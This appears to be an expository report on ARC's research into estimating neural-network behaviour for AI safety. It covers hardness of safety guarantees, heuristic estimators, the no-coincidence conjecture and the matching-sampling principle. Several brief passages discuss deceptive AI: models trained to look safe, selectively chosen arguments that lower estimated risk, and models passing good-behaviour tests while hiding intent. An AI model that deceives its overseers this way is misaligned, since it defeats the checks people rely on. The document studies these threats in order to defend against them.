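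Shorter explanations can be harder to find. *Towards Understanding and Harnessing the Potential of Clause Learning* notes that general resolution, a system for proving formulas unsatisfiable, can give exponentially shorter proofs than the basic backtracking method. In practice, the backtracking method still does better because it searches more efficiently.

ARC treats finding explanations as the main technical risk in its plan. ARC's *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?* argues that finding explanations would at least become a well-defined search problem if there were a formal definition of an explanation and a program to check one. ARC hopes that this search is no harder than finding and running the model, which would let developers build up the explanation during training. ARC offers no proof of this and acknowledges that explanations can be larger than what they explain. In the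 Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by simple rules, the rules take perhaps 200 bits to describe, but explaining a particular regularity might require describing a pattern of 250 cells.

*Obstacles in ARC's agenda* is more pessimistic. It argues that nobody knows how to choose which parts of a model are worth explaining when the search budget is limited, although explaining anything interesting depends on this choice.

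### The four demands together

The table combines the four demands on a guarantee. "Exact" covers both a yes-or-no answer about safety and an exact average. "Not required" means that someone may supply π.

| never errs | covers every network | precision | found from the weights alone | what follows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | exact | yes | impossible unless P = NP: safety is coNP-hard and exact averages are #P-hard |
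| yes | yes | exact | not required | impossible unless NP = coNP |
| yes | yes | within a fixed factor | not required | impossible unless NP = coNP, for maximum and average outputs |
| yes | yes | average to within 0.01 | yes | unknown, but likely if sampling can do without randomness |
| small chance of error | yes | exact | yes | impossible unless NP is contained in BPP |
| small chance of error | yes | average to within 0.01 | yes | possible by sampling, with no π |
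| yes | no | exact | yes | possible for some networks, such as those with few ReLU units |
| yes | no | exact | not required | possible for more networks, including factoring networks |
| wrong on some networks | yes | best guess | either | not ruled out by these theorems |

If we drop only the last demand and let someone supply π, the hardness result assumes NP ≠ coNP instead of P ≠ NP. This helps little if the guarantee must still cover every network. Dropping that requirement helps much more, because a developer who needs one safe network can discard those without proofs. Accepting lower precision helps only with averages, and only if the error is additive.

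### Is provable safety realistic for AI systems?

Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro argued in 2023 that people should build powerful AI systems that provably meet human requirements, using AI to help find the proofs. The hardness theorems are a weak objection to this plan because it doesn't require a proof for every network. No program can decide whether an arbitrary computer program is correct, yet engineers have proved an operating-system kernel correct by designing the code and the proof together. Developers could likewise keep changing an AI system until they can prove that it meets the requirements.

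They also wouldn't have to trust whatever finds the proof. Even a deceptive AI system could do the search, because a small, well-understood checker would reject a bad proof.

A developer can sometimes prove a property without analyzing most of the network. If a controller must never request a speed above 10, the developer can add a last step that computes 10 - ReLU(10 - y), where y is the network's original output. The result never exceeds 10, whatever network produced y.

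The best argument against provable safety is that a proof must account for every way the parts of a network could interact, including ways that have nothing to do with the behaviour in question. This argument doesn't depend on NP and coNP either, and ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* gives it as the reason provable guarantees for large networks are "unworkable as a long-term goal". In an image classifier, for example, one neuron might detect simple curves and pass its signal to a neuron that detects more complex ones. To prove what the second neuron does, researchers would have to rule out any other neuron cancelling the signal. They normally assume that no such neuron exists unless they find one, but they can't assume this in a proof.

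Suppose a thousand of these possible interactions each change an output by 0.01, up or down. If the signs are random, the total change is typically about 0.3, but a proof must allow for a total of 10 unless it shows that the changes partly cancel. ARC points out that people often can't prove that structure is absent, even when everyone believes it is. For example, cryptographers treat the outputs of certain hash functions as random but can't prove that they behave randomly.

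A supporter of provable safety could answer that developers should train networks in which such interactions are small or easy to bound. The disagreement is then about whether these networks can be as capable as the ones companies would otherwise build. Image classifiers lose accuracy when they are trained to be verifiable, which is evidence that they can't yet. Provable safety is already practical for a narrow controller with a few inputs and a property such as a speed limit. It looks much less promising for a large language model, because developers don't have bounds that stay tight across billions of weights or a formal definition of a dangerous answer, and they would need both.

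## Estimates from heuristic arguments and the no-coincidence conjecture

The hardness theorems don't rule out an algorithm that reads an explanation and returns a best guess, provided it is allowed to be wrong on some networks. ARC has spent several years trying to work out what such an algorithm should look like, starting from the observation that mathematicians often have good reasons to believe things they can't prove.

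### The presumption of independence

*Formalizing the presumption of independence* (Christiano, Neyman and Xu, 2022) describes the main principle of heuristic arguments. If we know the averages of two quantities but nothing about how they are related, we estimate the average of their product by multiplying the two averages. We revise the estimate if someone later finds a connection.

The three-variable network from the start of this report outputs 1 when the clauses (x1 or x2) and (not x1 or x3) both hold, so on Boolean inputs its output is c1 × c2. Each clause fails in one case out of four, so c1 and c2 each average 3/4. Presuming independence gives an estimate of 3/4 × 3/4 = 9/16, slightly above the true average of 1/2.

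The estimate is too high because both clauses contain x1. Someone can point this out, and the next step is then to look at each value of x1 separately:

| x1 | average of c1 | average of c2 | product of the distances from 3/4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/2 | 1 | (-1/4) × (1/4) = -1/16 |
| 1 | 1 | 1/2 | (1/4) × (-1/4) = -1/16 |

If the clauses are independent given x1, their covariance is -1/16, and the estimate becomes 9/16 - 1/16 = 1/2. This is exact because the only other variables, x2 and x3, are independent. In a large network nobody could check such independence, so it would be another presumption.

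The mathematician Terence Tao described both steps in 2012. His standard example is twin primes, which are pairs of primes that differ by 2. A random number up to N is prime with probability about 1/ln N, so if x being prime were independent of x + 2 being prime, there would be about N/(ln N)^2 such pairs up to N. Known corrections raise this estimate by about 30%. Nobody has proved that there are infinitely many twin primes, but this argument is a large part of why mathematicians believe there are.

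The same argument predicts infinitely many prime pairs of the form x and x + 1, which is badly wrong because one of the two numbers is always even.

Heuristic arguments are much easier to find than proofs because they only have to include the connections that someone has noticed. In the earlier example of a thousand small interactions in a network, a researcher making a heuristic argument could presume that the signs are unrelated.

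### Heuristic estimators

Christiano and colleagues want a program that always gives a number, unlike a proof checker, which can answer "proved", "disproved" or "don't know". Their heuristic estimator G takes a mathematical expression Y and a set of arguments Π, and returns a best guess of Y's value, written G(Y | Π). Π is a set because no single argument settles the value, so G has to combine the reasons for a high value with the reasons for a low one.

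They propose six properties that a good estimator should have:

- Its estimate of a constant is that constant.
- Its estimates are linear, so G(aX + bY | Π) = aG(X | Π) + bG(Y | Π).
- It respects proofs. Anyone who can prove that Y ≥ 0 can turn the proof into an argument that keeps the estimate at or above 0, whatever other arguments G receives.
- Irrelevant arguments don't change its estimates.
- Repeating or reordering the arguments doesn't change them either.
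- It presumes that two quantities are independent unless an argument gives a reason to think otherwise.

The fourth and sixth are informal, and in 2022 Christiano and colleagues knew of no estimator that had all six. Simple candidates fail. For example, suppose G returns the midpoint between the best lower and upper bounds proved so far, and suppose A and B are each 0 or 1 but too complicated to prove anything else about. G then gives 1/2 for each of AB, A(1 - B), (1 - A)B and (1 - A)(1 - B). The four products always add up to 1, but their estimates add up to 2. A more serious candidate, which tracks chosen correlations through a circuit, sometimes gives probabilities below 0 or above 1.

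Sampling fits the definition of a heuristic estimator, since the estimator G can ignore the heuristic arguments it is given and run the network on random inputs. Christiano and colleagues want to exclude sampling because it gives no reason for its answer. It works just as well on a circuit that has been deliberately scrambled to hide how it works. Requiring G to be deterministic wouldn't exclude sampling, because G could use a fixed list of random-looking inputs. Christiano and colleagues call the kind of estimator they want "deductive", but they have no formal definition of it.

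### How the estimates go wrong

An estimate can be wrong even if every argument behind it is valid. Fermat's last theorem, that a^n + b^n = c^n has no solutions in positive whole numbers for n above 2, is an example. The presumption of independence correctly suggests that solutions are unlikely for n = 4 and above. For n = 3, it predicts about three solutions among numbers up to a million and infinitely many in total, but there are none. Any large solution would have to come from a smaller one through a complicated algebraic identity, so the chances of finding solutions of different sizes are far from independent. Taking this into account moves the estimated probability of a solution from 1 to 0.

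In 1769 Leonhard Euler conjectured that a^4 + b^4 + c^4 = d^4 has no positive integer solutions. A very similar heuristic argument correctly predicts that solutions exist, and that there are infinitely many, spread very thinly. Noam Elkies found one in 1988, and the smallest has d = 422,481. Nothing in the basic heuristic arguments shows that this one is reliable and the other isn't.

More arguments don't always make an estimate more accurate. Suppose G is estimating A + B + C, where each term is 1 or -1 and nothing else is known about them, so its estimate is 0. A proof that A = 1 should raise the estimate to 1. But if B and C are both -1, the true total is -1, and the proof has increased the error from 1 to 2.

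This is a problem for safety because someone who wants a system to look safe could submit only the valid arguments that lower the estimated risk. Christiano and colleagues expect that a person who searches for misleading arguments will usually find some. Unlike a proof checker, a heuristic estimator doesn't protect developers from a deceptive source of arguments, because true statements can make its estimates worse. ARC has suggested penalising arguments for each computation they contain, which would favour short explanations over long selective lists, though such lists could still distort G's estimates.

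### Errors that nobody could predict

The six properties don't specify how G should combine arguments. *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) adds the principle that G shouldn't be able to predict its own errors.

Their example is the sum of the sixth decimal digits of √101, √102 and so on up to √120. Without any arguments, G treats each digit as equally likely to be anything from 0 to 9, so its estimate is 20 × 4.5 = 90. A proof that the first digit is 5 raises the estimate to 90.5, and a proof that the second is 4 brings it back to 90. After all twenty proofs, the estimate reaches the true value, 78. But before G is given any of the proofs, there is no reason to expect its estimate to fall.

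They turn this into two formal properties. The first is iterated estimation. If Π' is a subset of the arguments Π, then

G(G(Y | Π) | Π') = G(Y | Π')

In other words, G's guess about what it will think after reading more arguments is what it thinks now. The second is error orthogonality, which holds if

G((Y - G(Y | Π)) × G(X | Π1) | Π2) = 0

whenever Π1 and Π2 are subsets of Π. This means that an estimate of some other quantity X doesn't help G predict its error on Y. If it did, G could improve its estimate of Y by adding a multiple of its estimate of X.

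Both properties are natural for someone with consistent beliefs, but they are hard to use. G might satisfy the first merely by recognising expressions of the form G(Y | Π) and treating them as a special case. The properties also constrain only G's estimates of its own outputs, so they give little guidance on simple problems.

Christiano, Hilton and colleagues therefore try a substitute called accuracy. They choose a distribution of problems and replace G's opinion of its errors with the actual average error. An estimator f is accurate with respect to a predictor X if

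E[(Y - f(Y)) × X] = 0

where E is the average over the distribution. This is equivalent to saying that adding a multiple of X to f can't reduce its average squared error. They test the idea on two problems whose exact answers are #P-hard to compute.

### Products of normal variables

The first problem is to find the average product of n jointly normal variables, each with mean 0. Leon Isserlis showed in 1918 that it equals a sum over all the ways of pairing the variables up. For four variables with covariances s12, s13 and so on, it is

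s12 × s34 + s13 × s24 + s14 × s23

Twenty variables have 654,729,075 pairings, so an estimator might add up only some of them. If the chosen pairings have a regular structure, the estimator can add them up quickly even when there are exponentially many.

Suppose one argument gives the first two terms above, T = s12 × s34 + s13 × s24, and another gives the last two, U = s13 × s24 + s14 × s23. If the covariances are independent standard Gaussians, linear regression gives 2/3 × (T + U) as the best combination, and this estimate is accurate with respect to both T and U. The weight depends on how much the arguments overlap, and it is 2/3 here because each has two pairings and they share one.

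Finding the right weights requires counting the pairings that two arguments share, which Christiano, Hilton and colleagues prove is #P-hard. For any formula with three literals per clause, they build one set of pairings that represents all the assignments and another that represents all the ways of satisfying each clause separately. The pairings that belong to both sets correspond to the satisfying assignments, so counting them counts those assignments. The estimator was meant to avoid a hard counting problem, but combining two arguments with the right weights requires solving another.

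This rules out only weighted sums, although they conjecture that no other efficient method of combining the arguments is accurate either. Accepting approximate accuracy helps somewhat, because one can estimate the overlap by sampling pairings. But their algorithm can take exponential time when two arguments are almost the same.

### Permanents

The second problem is to estimate the permanent of a matrix. For a matrix with rows (a, b) and (c, d), the permanent is ad + bc. For larger matrices, it is the sum of all products formed by taking one entry from each row and each column.

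Different presumptions of independence give different estimates. Here they are for the matrix with rows (2, 1) and (1, 0), whose permanent is 1:

| what the estimate takes into account | formula | value |
|---|---|---|
| only the total of the entries | (a + b + c + d)^2 / 8 | 2 |
| products use one entry from each row | (a + b)(c + d) / 2 | 1.5 |
| products use one entry from each column | (a + c)(b + d) / 2 | 1.5 |
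| both rows and columns | row estimate × column estimate / total estimate | 1.125 |

The last line is a sensible way to combine the other three. It starts from 2 and multiplies by 3/4 for the rows and by 3/4 again for the columns. It is also nonnegative whenever the entries are. But it isn't accurate, even for matrices of 0s and 1s.

Linear regression gives an accurate combination when the entries are independent Gaussians. However, it sometimes gives a negative estimate for a matrix with no negative entries, whose permanent can't be negative. One example is a matrix with an odd number of rows that has a single 1 and zeros everywhere else.

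Christiano, Hilton and colleagues conclude that accuracy is not the right way to formalise the principle, because accuracy rules out a reasonable estimator, exact versions of it seem too hard to compute, and it depends on an arbitrary choice of distribution. They still believe the principle but have no formal version that satisfies them. They note that an algorithm in Neyman's thesis, *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024), is linear and respects proofs when it estimates the average output of logic circuits, but changes its estimates in response to uninformative arguments. So there is still no agreed test of whether a heuristic estimator is good.

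### The no-coincidence conjecture

Even a perfect estimator would be useless without a good argument as input. ARC bases its hope that such arguments exist on the mathematician Timothy Gowers's principle that outrageous coincidences in mathematics happen for a reason. If 11% of the digits of π turned out to be 3s, mathematicians would expect to find an explanation, though perhaps not a proof.

ARC tries to make this precise with reversible circuits. Every gate in such a circuit can run backwards, so different inputs always give different outputs. Take a reversible circuit C that turns 3n bits into 3n bits, and let P be the property that no input ending in n zeros gives an output ending in n zeros. The computational no-coincidence conjecture is that there is a polynomial-time verifier V, which reads C and an explanation π, such that:

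- for every circuit C with property P, V accepts some π whose length is polynomial in the size of C
- for 99% of random reversible circuits, V accepts no π at all

A random circuit here might have n^2 layers of n gates, with each gate applying a random reversible function to three randomly chosen bits.

To see why P would be an outrageous coincidence, suppose that a random circuit shuffles the 3n-bit strings completely at random. An input that ends in n zeros has 2n other bits, so there are 2^(2n) such inputs. Each has a chance of 2^-n of giving an output that ends in n zeros. If these events are roughly independent, the probability that none of them happens is

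(1 - 2^-n)^(2^(2n)) ≈ e^(-2^n)

because 1 - 2^-n is close to e^(-2^-n), and 2^(2n) × 2^-n = 2^n. For n = 10, about a million inputs end in ten zeros and we would expect 1,024 of them to give an output that does too. The probability of getting none is about 10^-445.

Some circuits do have P. The simplest example flips every bit, so an input that ends in n zeros gives an output that ends in n ones. Here π can just be the statement that the last n bits are always flipped, which V can easily check.

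Counting circuits gives a reason to think that large circuits with P always have some such structure. For n = 20, the random circuits described above have 400 layers of 20 gates, and there are at most about 2^231,000 of them. A random shuffle has P with probability about 2^-1,500,000. If circuits have P by coincidence at this rate, we shouldn't expect even one of these circuits to have it by luck. The conjecture also requires that a short π can describe the structure in every case.

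ARC's first version of the conjecture used ordinary circuits with a single output bit, and the surprising property was that the output is always 1. This property isn't surprising enough, because many natural kinds of random circuit nearly always compute a constant. A verifier could also have ignored π and tried a few random inputs. Sampling doesn't help V check P when n is large, because finding an input that violates P takes about 2^n attempts.

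### Why the NP-against-coNP argument doesn't apply

The conjecture requires V to accept a short explanation for every circuit with P, but it doesn't require V to be sound. V may accept circuits that lack P, provided it does so for at most 1% of random circuits. The conjecture is therefore compatible with the previous section's result, which rules out short explanations for every circuit with P only if V must be sound and NP ≠ coNP.

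This small allowance matters because the circuits that make P hard to decide are rare. To build one from a formula F with n variables, split the 3n bits into three blocks x, y and z. The circuit changes nothing if x satisfies F, and flips every bit of z otherwise. If z starts as all zeros, it ends as all zeros exactly when x satisfies F. The circuit therefore has P exactly when F is unsatisfiable, so deciding P is coNP-hard. (ARC's own footnote has "satisfiable" here, which must be a slip.)

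A sound verifier would need a short proof that F is unsatisfiable, but V can accept every circuit of this form. V would be wrong whenever F is satisfiable, but such circuits make up far less than 1% of random circuits.

Some wrong acceptances seem unavoidable. A circuit might leave its first n bits alone and scramble the other 2n with no visible pattern. Since the first n bits don't affect the rest, only 2^n inputs matter, and each has a 2^-n chance of violating P. Such a circuit satisfies P with probability about 1/e, or 37%. V has to accept every one that satisfies P, and there may be nothing to distinguish these from the ones that don't. So when V accepts, there is good reason to think that P might be true, but this is much weaker than a proof.

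The conjecture also says nothing about how long it takes to find π.

### Is the conjecture true?

Nobody is likely to settle the conjecture soon. If NP = coNP, there is a verifier that never errs, so the conjecture is true. Refuting it would therefore prove that NP ≠ coNP, and so that P ≠ NP, which theorists have failed to prove for over fifty years. A refutation based on a standard unproven assumption could be easier. Proving the conjecture may be impossible. ARC suspects that it doesn't follow from the usual axioms of mathematics, because a proof would have to show that no circuit has property P by luck.

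ARC reports that some researchers it has talked to share its intuition and others don't. Cryptographically scrambling a circuit that has P doesn't directly produce a counterexample, because π can contain the original circuit and the random choices used to scramble it. V can then repeat the scrambling, confirm that it gives the same circuit, and check the explanation of the original.

*Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, a post on an online forum, tests the conjecture in another way. It shows that, with an extra assumption, the conjecture implies a much stronger version of itself. Suppose V exists. If V wrongly accepts a circuit C, the π that V accepted and an input that violates P together form a short certificate of the mistake, so detecting mistakes is an NP problem. Because deciding whether a circuit lacks P is NP-complete, an efficient algorithm can translate C into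 a second circuit that lacks P exactly when V wrongly accepts C.

The improved verifier accepts C only if V accepts both circuits. If C has P, then accepting C is correct, so the second circuit also has P and has an explanation that V accepts. If V wrongly accepts C, the second circuit lacks P, and V may reject it. The extra assumption is that V does so at least some fixed fraction of the time. If that fraction is a half, ten rounds reduce the wrong acceptances from 1% to about 0.001%.

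This is weak support at best. Nobody has proved the assumption, and if the stronger claim looks doubtful, a conjecture that implies it becomes less likely too. The post's author leans towards thinking the conjecture is false. But each round makes the verifier slower, and by the author's estimate its running time could grow exponentially as the permitted error shrinks. One reader replied that the stronger version seems plausible if the verifier is allowed to be that slow, so it gives little reason to doubt the original. If the running time grew slowly enough, repeated rounds could push the error rate below one circuit in the whole family, in which case V would never be wrong and NP would equal coNP.

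### From circuits to random networks

Reversible circuits are very different from neural networks. A similar conjecture for neural networks requires random networks that behave like random functions, so that a strange pattern in their outputs is a real coincidence. Dunbar and Aaronson (2025), in *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, work out when random networks behave this way.

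They study very wide networks with independent Gaussian weights, scaled so that signals neither grow nor shrink from layer to layer. Their theorem is that the outputs for different inputs become nearly independent as depth increases exactly when the activation function σ is nonlinear and

E[σ(z)] = 0

for a standard Gaussian z. The function tanh meets this condition because its positive and negative values cancel. ReLU doesn't, since it is never negative and its average is 1/√(2π), or about 0.40. Subtracting 0.40 from every ReLU fixes this.

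The proof follows the correlation k between the signals that two inputs produce. Each layer replaces k with a power series in k whose constant term is E[σ(z)]^2 / E[σ(z)^2]. If σ has mean 0, the constant term is 0, so uncorrelated signals stay uncorrelated and other correlations shrink towards 0. For ReLU the constant term is 1/π, so even unrelated inputs have a correlation of 0.32 after one layer. For two inputs that start with a correlation of 0.5, the series gives:

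| layers | ReLU | ReLU minus 0.40 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.61 | 0.43 |
| 2 | 0.68 | 0.36 |
| 5 | 0.81 | 0.18 |

A deep random ReLU network therefore gives almost the same output for most inputs of equal size. If its output is never negative on a million inputs, the explanation may then be uninteresting. ARC had the same problem with ordinary circuits.

The theorem relies on an approximation that ignores some effects of finite width, and the width may have to grow exponentially with depth. For networks of polynomial size, Dunbar and Aaronson show only that the dependence between outputs is polynomially small, whereas for random reversible circuits it is exponentially small.

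They then propose a conjecture for tanh networks with n inputs, n outputs and a depth proportional to log n. A network has the property if none of the 2^n inputs made of 1s and -1s gives an output whose n values are all negative. The rest is as before: V must accept some explanation for every network with the property, and must reject every explanation for 99% of random networks.

As stated, this property doesn't seem rare enough. Each input has a 2^-n chance of giving an all-negative output, so with 2^n inputs we expect one such input on average. If the outputs were independent, about 37% of random networks would have the property, and V couldn't accept all of those while rejecting 99% of networks. Looking at only half of the output values would fix this, since we would then expect 2^(n/2) violations, and the chance of none would be about e^(-2^(n/2)).

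Dunbar and Aaronson take no position on whether their conjecture is true, so their theorem provides a way to test the idea, not evidence for it. ARC's conjecture is that every circuit with P has an explanation, so a single family of exceptions would refute it, however rarely that family occurred. It therefore seems too strong to suggest, as Dunbar and Aaronson do, that if ARC's conjecture is false, circuits that nobody can explain may be common and we should expect to find them inside AI models. ARC does say that a refutation might make it lose faith that neural networks are explainable in its sense, and change its research direction.

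## Matching sampling with help from the training process

The no-coincidence conjecture is about recognising circuits with one strange property. To estimate the probability of a catastrophe, ARC needs an algorithm that returns a number and a standard for its accuracy. In 2025, ARC chose sampling as the standard. Its matching sampling principle is the conjecture that an algorithm reasoning from a network's structure can estimate the network's average output at least as accurately as sampling can in the same time.

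Sampling already reaches this precision for every network, so the principle doesn't imply more precise answers in general. ARC wants a different method because it expects that method to do much better than sampling on trained networks.

### A first statement

M_θ denotes a network with architecture M and parameters θ. Its input x is a string of n random bits and its output is a number. This setup can also cover realistic inputs, such as pictures of animals, because the first part of M can be a generator that produces them from the random bits.

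The principle says that every architecture M has an estimator G, which takes θ, an explanation π and a tolerance ε. For every θ there is some π, no longer than a constant times the length of θ, such that for every ε above 0:

1. G takes no longer than a constant times 1/ε^2 forward passes (runs of the network on one input)
2. (G(θ, π, ε) - E[M_θ(x)])^2 ≤ ε^2 × Var[M_θ(x)]
3. G is mechanistic

E is the average over x and Var is the variance. The first two conditions describe sampling, where the average of N = 1/ε^2 independent runs has an expected squared error of Var/N. With ε = 0.01, G may take about as long as 10,000 runs, and its error must be at most a hundredth of the output's standard deviation.

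ARC gives two reasons for limiting the length of π. Developers would have to build π while they train the network, so updating it can't take much longer than updating the weights. ARC also thinks that a network with far more structure than its own parameters could describe would be an outrageous coincidence.

### The explanation can contain the answer

This version is trivial and requires no understanding of the network, because π can be the average output itself and G can copy it.

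ARC repairs this by giving the network a second input c, called the context. In a chatbot, for example, c could be the prompt and x the random numbers that help to choose each word. Someone fixes π first, and then c is drawn at random. G has to estimate the average over x for that particular c, and its accuracy is averaged over contexts:

E_c[(G(θ, π, c, ε) - E_x[M_θ(c, x)])^2] ≤ ε^2 × E_c[Var_x[M_θ(c, x)]]

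If c has 100 bits, there are about 10^30 different averages, far too many to list in π. An explanation that helps with most of them has to describe something they have in common.

G doesn't have to be accurate for every c. In some architectures, c could encode an arbitrary program for the network to run, and a π written before c is chosen can't explain that program.

### What "mechanistic" means

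Suppose π contains only a crude argument that the average output is 0, and G runs the network on 100 inputs and gets 1 every time. Sampling would estimate the average as 1. A mechanistic estimator would return 100/2^n, or about 0.0001 for n = 20, because it counts the 100 outputs it has computed and keeps its estimate of 0 for all the others. If the output is always 1, ARC believes that a short explanation of this exists, but G may not return 1 until it receives that explanation.

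In the Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), ARC researcher Mike Winer gives the working rule that a mechanistic method never relies on the assumption that unobserved behaviour resembles observed behaviour. The rule also applies to the parts of a network, so a correlation between two neurons on 100 samples does not justify concluding that they are correlated in general.

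His example uses the whole numbers up to 2^30. A number scores 1 if it has an even number of prime factors and -1 if it has an odd number, and the task is to estimate the average score. Sampling adds up the scores of m random numbers and divides by m. A mechanistic method could presume that scores average 0 and are unrelated to each other, add up the same m scores, and divide by 2^30. The two methods do the same computations and differ only in their conclusions about the unsampled numbers.

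The mechanistic method is much more accurate than sampling here if its presumptions hold. If the scores behave like coin flips, their true average is typically about 0.00003 from 0, so an estimate close to 0 is off by about that much. A sample of 1,000 numbers is typically off by about 0.03. Mathematicians have proved that the scores average 0 in the long run, but not that they are unrelated. If they are related, ARC expects that some argument explains how, and someone could add that argument to π.

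The m numbers in this example can be chosen at random. ARC's rule of thumb in 2025 was that a mechanistic algorithm avoids random sampling, though ARC admitted this wasn't quite right. Winer allows an algorithm to choose at random what to examine, but not to generalise from what it examined on the grounds that the choice was random.

None of this formally defines "mechanistic", and ARC has no formal definition. This is a serious gap because the other two conditions are easy to meet. As with heuristic estimators, G could run the network on a fixed list of inputs. A standard construction can generate a good enough list from two numbers, each as long as one input, which are short enough to fit in π. For any single value of ε, sampling from such a list therefore meets every requirement except being mechanistic, and nearly all of the conjecture's content depends on that requirement.

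Without a definition of "mechanistic", nobody can prove the principle in general, and its defenders can tell anyone who claims to refute it that they have misunderstood the term. ARC says its researchers agree well enough on what counts as mechanistic for the principle to guide their work. They can also compare a particular estimator's speed and accuracy with those of sampling, by proof or experiment, without defining the term.

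### Why #P-hardness isn't an obstacle

An exact average can be #P-hard to compute, but the principle only requires an exact answer when G has time to try every input. For a formula network with n variables, recovering the number of satisfying assignments by rounding requires an estimate within 2^-(n+1) of the true average. If half of the assignments satisfy the formula, the standard deviation is 1/2, so ε must be below 2^-n and G may take as long as 4^n runs. If only one assignment satisfies it, the standard deviation is about 2^(-n/2), and G may take about 4 × 2^n runs. Both limits exceed the 2^n runs needed to try every assignment.

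Unsatisfiable formulas need a separate argument. Their output is always 0, so the variance is 0 and G has to be exactly right, even when it has time for only one run. Sampling is exactly right because every run gives 0. A mechanistic estimator can't infer from one run that all the others give the same output, so π has to include the fact that the output never varies.

G also has to accept this statement without checking it, since otherwise π would be a short proof that the formula is unsatisfiable, and NP would equal coNP. The principle allows this because it requires only that a good π exist. A false π may lead G to a wrong answer.

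### From matching to beating

ARC defends the principle by arguing that anything sampling can detect must have a cause, which π can describe. Suppose a circuit with 100 input bits outputs 1 on 49% of inputs, while a simple heuristic argument gives 50%. About 10,000 random runs would reveal the difference.

One possible cause is that only the first ten bits affect the output, and that 49% of their 1,024 combinations happen to give 1. π would include the fact that the other 90 bits don't matter. It wouldn't need to include the 49%, because G can compute this by trying the combinations. If there isn't time to try them all, G can treat the rest as equally likely to give 0 or 1.

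If the 1,024 outputs are like independent coin flips, the typical errors of the two methods are:

| runs | sampling | G, given that only ten bits matter |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.158 | 0.016 |
| 100 | 0.050 | 0.015 |
| 512 | 0.022 | 0.011 |
| 1,024 | 0.016 | 0 |

The explanation reduces the estimate's error by a factor of ten with ten runs, but only by half with 512. ARC expects many networks to have some range of ε where structure helps this little, which is why the principle is limited to matching sampling.

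ARC hopes that an estimator that matches sampling on every network will do far better than sampling on networks with a lot of structure, and it expects trained networks to have such structure. The principle doesn't guarantee this improvement, because an estimator could match sampling on every network without ever beating it.

Matching sampling is almost useless for rare events. *ARC's outperforming random sampling explained*, an online guide to the idea, uses the example of a combination lock that opens on only one combination. If the lock has a million combinations, the average output is one in a million and the standard deviation is about one in a thousand. With 100 runs, the principle allows an error of one in 10,000. That is a hundred times the true average, so an estimator that always returns 0 is easily accurate enough.

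The same is true of any rare event. If its probability is p, the permitted error is smaller than p only when G gets more than about 1/p runs, and that many samples would probably include the event too. The benefit for preventing rare catastrophes therefore has to come from beating sampling, which ARC only hopes to do.

The principle probably also covers more sophisticated forms of sampling, such as importance sampling, which draws inputs from a distribution that makes the rare event more common and then reweights the results to correct for this. One can treat the whole procedure as a larger network that takes random bits as input. Its average output is the same as the original network's, so an estimator that matches plain sampling on the larger network matches importance sampling on the original. This requires G to work for the larger network too, and the principle allows a different G for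 each architecture.

The broadest version is a conjecture that Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) make, and call bold, in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*. They conjecture that a mechanistic procedure can match any estimation procedure if it is given information about how the parameters were trained or selected. This would mean, for example, that one could estimate how often one chess program beats another by reasoning about the rules and the strengths of their strategies, without having them play.

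### Explanations built during training

The principle doesn't say how to find π, so ARC has a second version called "train and explain". Let T be a training algorithm that turns a random seed s into parameters θ. The seed determines the initial weights and the random choices of training data. For every T there should be an explaining algorithm E that turns the same seed into π and takes at most a constant factor longer than T. The accuracy condition is the same, except that it also averages over seeds.

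E can use the seed to follow every step of training, and ARC hopes E can add to π as each piece of structure appears in the weights. If E took exactly as long as T, training and explaining together would take twice as long as training alone, which ARC considers a small sacrifice for avoiding a catastrophe.

The original principle is the special case where T and E have unlimited computing power. T can then choose the parameters that are hardest to estimate, and E can find the most helpful explanation.

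Inspecting the finished network might not be enough. Winer notes that most cryptographers believe a program, including a trained network, can be rewritten so that no efficient inspector learns more from its code than from its inputs and outputs. An explainer that monitored training could record the network's structure before it became hidden. Winer thinks this monitoring is necessary for estimates to stay reliable when a network has, in effect, been trained to look safe.

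### Explanations that nobody can check

In this version, ARC doesn't require G to check π, mainly because the training algorithm T could work by search. Suppose T generates a million random networks and keeps the one with the highest average output. If the averages follow a bell curve, the highest will be nearly five standard deviations above the mean. Nothing in that network's structure explains its high average, because T only selected it from a million random networks.

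E can observe that T picked the winner this way, so it can state in π that the average is unusually high. But E has no short proof that G could check, so G has to accept the statement without verifying it.

ARC considered requiring explanations that G can check and multiplying G's time limit by |θ|, the number of bits in θ, to compensate. This works if each θ gives a completely random function with outputs of 0 and 1. Among the 2^|θ| possible settings of θ, the worst has an average output about √|θ| standard deviations from 1/2. While sampling's error is larger than this, G can match it by returning 1/2. Once sampling is more accurate, G has enough time to try every input. But for a network with a billion parameters, G could take more than a billion times as long as sampling, so ARC prefers explanations that G doesn't check.

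A developer who uses "train and explain" must therefore trust E instead of checking π. This is reasonable if the developer wrote and ran E, and if someone has proved that E and G give accurate estimates on average over seeds. Accepting π from an AI system that might try to appear safe would be a mistake. The guarantee also allows E to fail badly on a few seeds, as long as the average error stays low.

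### Random formulas as a counterexample

The informal notes *refuting NCP* search random 3-SAT formulas for facts without short explanations. A random formula with many clauses per variable almost certainly has no satisfying assignment, but proofs of this are usually exponentially long in the proof systems researchers have studied.

The notes also include the reply that ARC wants a heuristic argument, not a proof. There is a short heuristic argument for formulas with enough clauses. An assignment satisfies a random three-part clause with probability 7/8. A random formula with 100 variables and 1,000 clauses therefore has 2^100 × (7/8)^1000, or about 10^-28, satisfying assignments on average, so it is very unlikely to have any.

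This simple argument fails with fewer clauses. For 1,000 variables and 4,500 clauses, it predicts an average of about 10^40 satisfying assignments per formula, yet almost all such formulas have none. A few unusual formulas with enormous numbers of satisfying assignments raise the average. In 2002, physicists found a better heuristic argument, which predicts that formulas stop being satisfiable at about 4.27 clauses per variable, in line with experiments. ARC would expect a good argument like this to exist, but it was much harder to find than the simple one.

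### Facts about the world

David Matolcsi, a former ARC researcher, objects that much of what a network learns has no explanation inside the network. For example, a language model continues "Barack" with "Obama" because people wrote the two words together, and analyzing the weights won't show why they did. π has to include such facts as assumptions. But it can't also include the assumption that the model behaves well whenever someone asks it to, because a deceptive model would pass the same test.

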